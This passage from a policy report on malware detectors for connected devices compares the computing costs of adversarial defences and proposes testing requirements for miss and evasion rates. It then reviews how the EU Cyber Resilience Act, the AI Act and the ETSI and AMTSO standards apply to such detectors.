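A defence can add work during training, which the developer carries out, or each time the detector scans a file. Only the added scanning work matters for a camera or a router. The last column of the table is inferred from the reported workloads, since these experiments used Android apps, Windows programs or network traffic and ran on ordinary computers.

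| Defence | Extra work for each scan | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None, if the model stays the same size | On any device that can run the original model |
| Simple monotone model | None | On the device |
| MalSets | A large text model has to process each unfamiliar feature | Cloud |
| Chunk voting | One run for each chunk | Larger gateway or cloud |
| Random deletion | About 1,000 runs | Cloud |
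| Sandbox or several detectors | Seconds to minutes | Cloud, with some checks at the gateway |
| Query limits | Very little | Cloud |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi list adversarial training as too computationally demanding for production because it multiplies training time by 8 to 12. But a vendor trains the model only once per update, and the finished model scans files as fast as before. They put the overhead of smoothing methods such as chunk voting at 4 to 22 times, and this overhead applies to every file scanned.

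Random deletion runs the detector on 1,000 copies of a file, but each copy keeps only 0.5% of the bytes, so together they contain about five times as many bytes as the original. A server can handle that, but a microcontroller with half a megabyte of memory has little room for it.

Infrequent updates are a bigger obstacle than limited hardware to using adversarially trained detectors on small devices. Adversarial training worked well over time only with monthly updates, and many connected devices rarely receive any. A hardened detector that nobody updates may resist disguised versions of old malware for years while missing most new malware, judging by the F1 score of 0.295. Device malware is also scarce, so developers have few samples to alter for training. Running the detector on a gateway that an internet provider updates would avoid the update problem but not the shortage of samples.

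Query limits and secret models offer little protection when the detector runs on the device. An attacker can buy the same camera, copy the detector out of it and test files in private, much as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance. Giving each device its own secret key would make one stolen copy less useful against the others, but an attacker could still practise on a similar model.

A simple monotone model needs no secrecy, its guarantee against additions doesn't expire, and it takes no more computing than an ordinary linear model. Its main drawback is false alarms, which may be easier to manage on a camera than on a laptop because the camera runs a small set of programs that the manufacturer already knows. The manufacturer could exempt those exact files by their cryptographic fingerprints. Exempting anything that resembles them would give attackers something to imitate, as Cylance's trusted game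 did.

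## What should be required of a detector that protects connected devices?

Buyers should require evidence of how much malware a detector misses, including malware that an attacker has adapted to evade it, and a plan for what happens after a miss. EU law sets security requirements for anti-malware software, but neither that law nor the main voluntary standards set a maximum miss rate or require an evasion test. For now, buyers who want either one have to write it into their contracts.

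### Seven requirements and how to check them

An independent laboratory could run the checks in this table that involve malware, and a buyer could run the rest on a sample device.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A stated miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Test the finished product on malware and harmless programs, using the same settings for both |
| Separate results by device type and over time | Report both rates for each processor type and operating system, and repeat the test every month on new malware |
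| A stated evasion rate against an adaptive attacker | Give a skilled team malware that the product catches and a fixed budget, then count the programs that get past it and still work |
| Signed updates, with an alarm if they stop arriving | Send the device altered, outdated and interrupted updates, then cut it off from the update server |
| A safe action for uncertain verdicts | Submit files with middling scores, and disconnect the cloud service during a scan |
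| A second layer that works differently | Test the second layer on the malware that got past the first |
| Records of what the detector passed | Let a harmless test file through, declare it malicious, and time how long it takes to find and remove every copy |

### How many files a test needs

A small test can make a detector look better than it is. If a detector's true miss rate is 1%, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent samples is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 samples. A laboratory that finds no misses in 299 samples can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, it must test about 3,000 harmless programs without a false alarm. If the detector misses ten of 1,000 malicious samples, the measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%.

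These sample sizes apply to each type of device separately. The makers of the FlyLegit botnet built their malware for seven processor types, so showing a miss rate below 1% on each would take about 2,100 samples. An average across all types could be low even if the detector performs badly on some of them. Suppose 90% of the test malware targets one processor type, and the detector misses 2% of it but 40% of the rest. The average miss rate would be 5.8%, far below the 40% for the less common devices.

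*Guidelines for Testing of IoT Security Products* (2022), a voluntary guide from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), covers products that protect a whole network, such as a security box or a router with added protection. It recommends testing with malware built for the processors common in connected devices, and separating results by platform and severity. It also advises testers not to accept limited hardware as an excuse for misses or false alarms.

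Device malware often takes orders from an attacker's server, which may have gone offline before the test. If the malware then does nothing harmful, AMTSO's guide doesn't count a failure to block it as a miss. But if a Mirai sample has lost its server and still scans the internet for victims, the product should catch it. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running each sample with the protection switched off, ideally both before and after the test.

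A network product can stop an attack at several stages. It might let an intruder's first command reach a camera but block the camera from downloading the malware, and AMTSO recommends that testers give credit for that block. Buyers should also check whether a test included attacks between devices on the same network. AMTSO calls these "extremely difficult and expensive" to detect in homes and small offices, but Kimwolf could spread this way.

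Test results should be dated because detectors get worse with age. A monthly test should therefore use malware that first appeared after the model's training ended. If a device rarely receives updates, the laboratory should test the version of the detector that customers have, even if the vendor offers a newer one.

### What an evasion test should report

A report of an evasion rate should also state what the testers knew about the model, how many tries they had for each program, how long they worked and which kinds of change they could make, because the rate is hard to interpret without these details. The testers should start with malware that the product catches, confirm that each altered program still works, and count a program as evasive if any of their methods got it past the product.

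Different buyers need results for different numbers of tries. Suppose a laboratory reports that 4% of malicious programs got past a detector on the first try, 15% within 20 tries and 40% within 300. A company whose cloud service limits submissions might reasonably use the figure for 20. If the detector runs on a camera that anyone can buy and test at home, the figure for 300 is more relevant and may still be too low.

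After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to test their models with publicly available toolkits that generate adversarial examples. This testing is an easy minimum, but it doesn't replace a team that adapts its attacks to the product. A detector that resists one attack may still fail badly against another, as one of the hardened Android detectors did.

AMTSO suggests that skilled testers build new malware on an isolated network to check claims about protection from unknown threats. This tests whether a product can recognise new malware, but it isn't an adaptive test, since the testers don't have to change the malware in response to the product's verdicts. Laboratories should repeat the adaptive test after major model updates, because ordinary retraining can undo a detector's hardening. They should publish only the rates and give the evasive files only to the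 vendor.

### Updates, second layers and records

A digital signature lets a device confirm that an update came unaltered from the vendor. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), a draft from a European standards organisation, would require this check for detection models as well as ordinary software. Most products would also have to reject outdated versions, and all would have to return to a working version if an update failed. Where feasible, vendors would release updates in stages and withdraw faulty ones automatically. These two measures could have limited the damage from the 2010 antivirus update that disrupted hospitals.

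However, a signature doesn't ensure that an update arrives. Malware with full control of a device can block downloads, as some of the Russian operators' malware did, and can suppress any warning from the device. No product can prevent this by itself, so the vendor's server or the gateway has to raise an alarm when a device stops checking for updates.

The CERT Coordination Center recommends inspecting downloads on the network or at the email server as well as on the receiving computer. It also advises vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Buyers then have to decide whether to block a file when two detectors disagree. Suppose each detector misses 5% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files, and their errors are independent. Blocking every file that either detector flags would miss 0.25% of malware and block about 2% of harmless files. Blocking only files that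 both flag would reduce the share of harmless files blocked to 0.01%, but miss almost 10% of malware.

| Rule for blocking | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either detector flags the file | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both detectors flag it | 9.75% | 0.01% |

The ETSI draft would require products in company networks and more critical settings to have several independent indicators, where technically feasible, before acting on a detection. This guards against wrongly blocking harmless files, but a vendor that required all the indicators to agree would be using the rule in the second row and would miss more malware. The draft does not require a similar check on files that the product is about to pass. A sensible compromise is to raise an alert or isolate the file if either detector flags it, and delete it only if both do.

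A second layer in the cloud also depends on the product sending it data. Under the draft, if a product can analyse malware locally, users must be able to stop it from uploading files or revealing to the vendor which files they have. The vendor should therefore publish a separate miss rate for customers who turn this sharing off.

Records allow someone to find a miss later. The ETSI draft's examples of events to record include detections, updates and configuration changes, but not files that the product passed. After a miss, investigators need records of those files. For each new program, the detector should record a fingerprint, the time, the score, the model version and the action taken. If the vendor later learns that a file was malicious, it can use the fingerprint to find the affected devices.

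At about 100 bytes each, records of 1,000 programs would take up 100 kilobytes. That is a lot for the smallest chips but very little for a gateway, where malware on the device can't erase them. A fingerprint finds only exact copies, so investigators would need the other details in each record to look for rebuilt versions. AMTSO warns that some malware changes a device's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, so deleting the malware file may not be enough. A device therefore also needs a way to restore firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

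### The same verdict on a router and an infusion pump

Suppose a detector estimates a 30% chance that a program running on a device is malware. The device might be a home router or a hospital infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate. The right response depends on how much disruption each action would cause and how much damage it would prevent.

Write *K* for the cost of the disruption, which is the same whether or not the program is malicious. Write *B* for the damage that the action prevents if the program is malware. With *q* as the probability of malware, the action is worthwhile when *q* × *B* > *K*, or

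*q* > *K* / *B*.

This is the earlier cost rule for the case where removing malware is as disruptive as a false alarm. The costs in the table are illustrative.

| Action | Cost (*K*) | Damage prevented (*B*) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router: stop the program and restore signed firmware | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Pump: stop the infusion | 500 | 600 | 83% |
| Pump: disconnect it from the network but continue the infusion | 5 | 300 | 1.7% |

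At a 30% probability of malware, the router should stop the program and restore its firmware, although the household will briefly lose its internet connection. Stopping the pump would prevent 180 units of damage on average but cause 500. Disconnecting it would prevent 90 and cause 5, so the pump should leave the network, continue the infusion and alert a nurse. With these figures, disconnecting is better even if the program is certainly malware, because its net benefit would be 295 units, compared with 100 for stopping the pump.

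If there are signs that malware has changed the dose, disconnecting the pump from the network would prevent much less harm, and staff should move the patient to another pump immediately. Stopping the first pump then poses very little risk to the patient, so the hospital can restore that pump's software even if the evidence of malware is weak.

A low threshold for holding back suspicious updates makes sense if the pump installs software only between patients, because a delay then causes little disruption. If the cloud service doesn't respond, both devices should hold back the new program and keep doing their main job.

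The router example also shows why owners can't be left to set all the requirements. Most of the 20 units of damage might be done to strangers, for example if the router joins a botnet that attacks them. If the owner would suffer only half a unit of it, restoring the firmware would never be worth one unit of disruption to the owner, even with a perfect detector.

### Binding law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, including routers, cameras and antivirus software. SpringLex's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) reproduces the Act's list of "important" products, with anti-malware software in Class I. Important products face stricter checks than ordinary ones, but manufacturers can assess Class I products themselves, without an outside body, if they fully apply a recognised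 European standard.

The CRA requires security appropriate to the risk, no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and a way to deliver security updates. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Products must also protect their essential functions, limit the harm they do to other networks and record relevant internal activity. Users can opt out of the recording, but they may then lose the records needed to trace a miss. None of these requirements sets a maximum miss rate or requires an evasion test.

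The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. These duties began on September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) describes the 24-hour deadline and gives December 11, 2027, as the start date for most other obligations. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), a draft amendment from July would give standards writers two more months without changing the Act's own dates.

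Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a product placed on the market before December 11, 2027, generally has to meet the new product requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The reporting duties apply regardless of the product's age and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting it. CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* reports that wireless devices remain subject to earlier cybersecurity rules for radio equipment until December 11, 2027, when a 2026 regulation will replace those rules.

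A single missed file probably isn't a reportable vulnerability in the detector, but a general bypass might be, since the CERT Coordination Center published the Cylance bypass as a vulnerability. A vendor that learned criminals were using a similar method against its product would arguably have to report the bypass under the CRA.

The infusion pump falls outside the CRA because EU medical-device law covers it. In the United States, federal law requires makers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities when they apply to sell a device. They must also make security updates available. The FDA's more detailed cybersecurity guidance isn't binding. Neither the law nor the guidance sets a maximum miss rate for malware detectors.

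### Is a malware detector a high-risk AI system?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical minimums. Developers of these systems must address attacks such as adversarial examples where appropriate. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so buyers of a high-risk detector would at least get a figure.

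Most malware detectors probably aren't high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water or power network, can be high-risk. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* reproduces the Act's explanation that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" shouldn't count as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rules, and this one concerns infrastructure rather than consumer or medical products.

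AI built into a product can also be high-risk if it meets two conditions described in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. AI counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

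A detector in a home router would probably not qualify as a safety component. One inside an infusion pump might, because a false alarm that stopped the pump could harm a patient. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition by tying a component's safety function to the purpose its provider intends. Building AI into a regulated product doesn't by itself give the AI a safety function.

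Before that amendment, a Commission document supported a broader reading. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the document expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. Inside Privacy's *When Is a Safety Component of Radio Equipment a High-Risk AI System* also warned that the duties could cover many, if not all, AI safety components in connected radio equipment. It therefore remains uncertain whether detectors built into such devices count as high-risk.

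The answer will have little immediate effect, because the amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for stand-alone uses, including critical infrastructure, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

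### Voluntary standards

The ETSI draft is the most directly relevant standard because it deals only with anti-malware software. Public consultation on it ran from August 9 to October 8, 2026, according to the ETSI project listing. The standard will remain voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises it, authorities will presume that a product following it meets the CRA requirements it covers.

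The draft mainly concerns the security of the antivirus product itself. It covers how the product identifies malware only where this affects matters such as the product's privileges, its handling of input or its dependence on outside data. Its technical requirements include no maximum miss rate and no evasion test. A vendor could therefore meet the standard with a well-protected product that misses most malware.

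ETSI lists evasion among the threats to a product. The countermeasures include protection against tampering, authentic updates, event records and recovery after a failure. These help a vendor respond to a miss, but none measures how easily malware can evade the model.

The draft also rates the risk of evasion for anti-malware functions inside other applications, such as a file scanner in a chat program. It scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 each by averaging several risk factors, then multiplies the two scores. Evasion gets 1 for both, for a total of 1 out of 25. The draft defines a likelihood of 1 as a rare threat that needs several preconditions. This likelihood score is hard to reconcile with the Cylance bypass, which required only added text, although the draft assumes that such scanners run in a generally trusted environment.

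ETSI has a separate voluntary standard, EN 304 223, for securing AI systems in general. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines common terms for developers to use about evasion and describes the known defences. Neither sets an acceptable miss rate for malware detectors. AMTSO's guide comes closest to a usable test, but it has no pass mark and doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the product's verdicts.

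### Should rules set a maximum miss rate?

The main objection to a fixed limit is that vendors would tune their products to the test. Suppose a vendor has already seen 80% of the test malware and blocks all of it by fingerprint. If its detector misses 20% of unfamiliar malware, the published miss rate will be only 4%. Laboratories can reduce this problem by using new, secret samples and reporting results for unfamiliar malware separately. Some of the problem would remain, especially for connected devices, because malware samples for some processor types are scarce.

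A fixed limit would also become outdated as malware changes. The result would depend heavily on the samples, since the same product could pass with common malware and fail with new families. In an evasion test, it would also depend on the testers' skill, because an inexperienced team may find nothing where a better one would succeed. A vendor might look for the weakest approved laboratory. By contrast, an inspector can usually establish whether a product rejects an unsigned update, which may be one reason standards concentrate on such features.

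These objections are strong arguments against writing one permanent number into law, but they don't justify leaving detection unmeasured. A rule could require vendors to publish their rates of misses and false alarms, the date and source of the samples, and the evasion rate under a stated limit on what the attacker can do. Regulators could have the same team test several products, which would make the comparison fairer even if the team didn't find every weakness. They would also need to cap false alarms, so that vendors couldn't reduce misses by blocking large amounts of harmless software.

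Such a rule would fit the CRA's aim of setting objectives without prescribing technology. Under AMTSO's guide, which already follows this principle, a product that enforces a list of permitted connections should receive the same score as one that uses machine learning if both protect users equally well.

The CRA already allows any public or private organisation to set stricter cybersecurity requirements for the products it buys. EU countries can also impose stricter requirements on the technology that essential organisations use, but they can't add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling products the CRA covers.

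A hospital could require separate test results for its pumps and set its own limits based on the harm a miss or an interruption would cause. Few households could negotiate such terms, but an internet provider that buys routers for its customers could.
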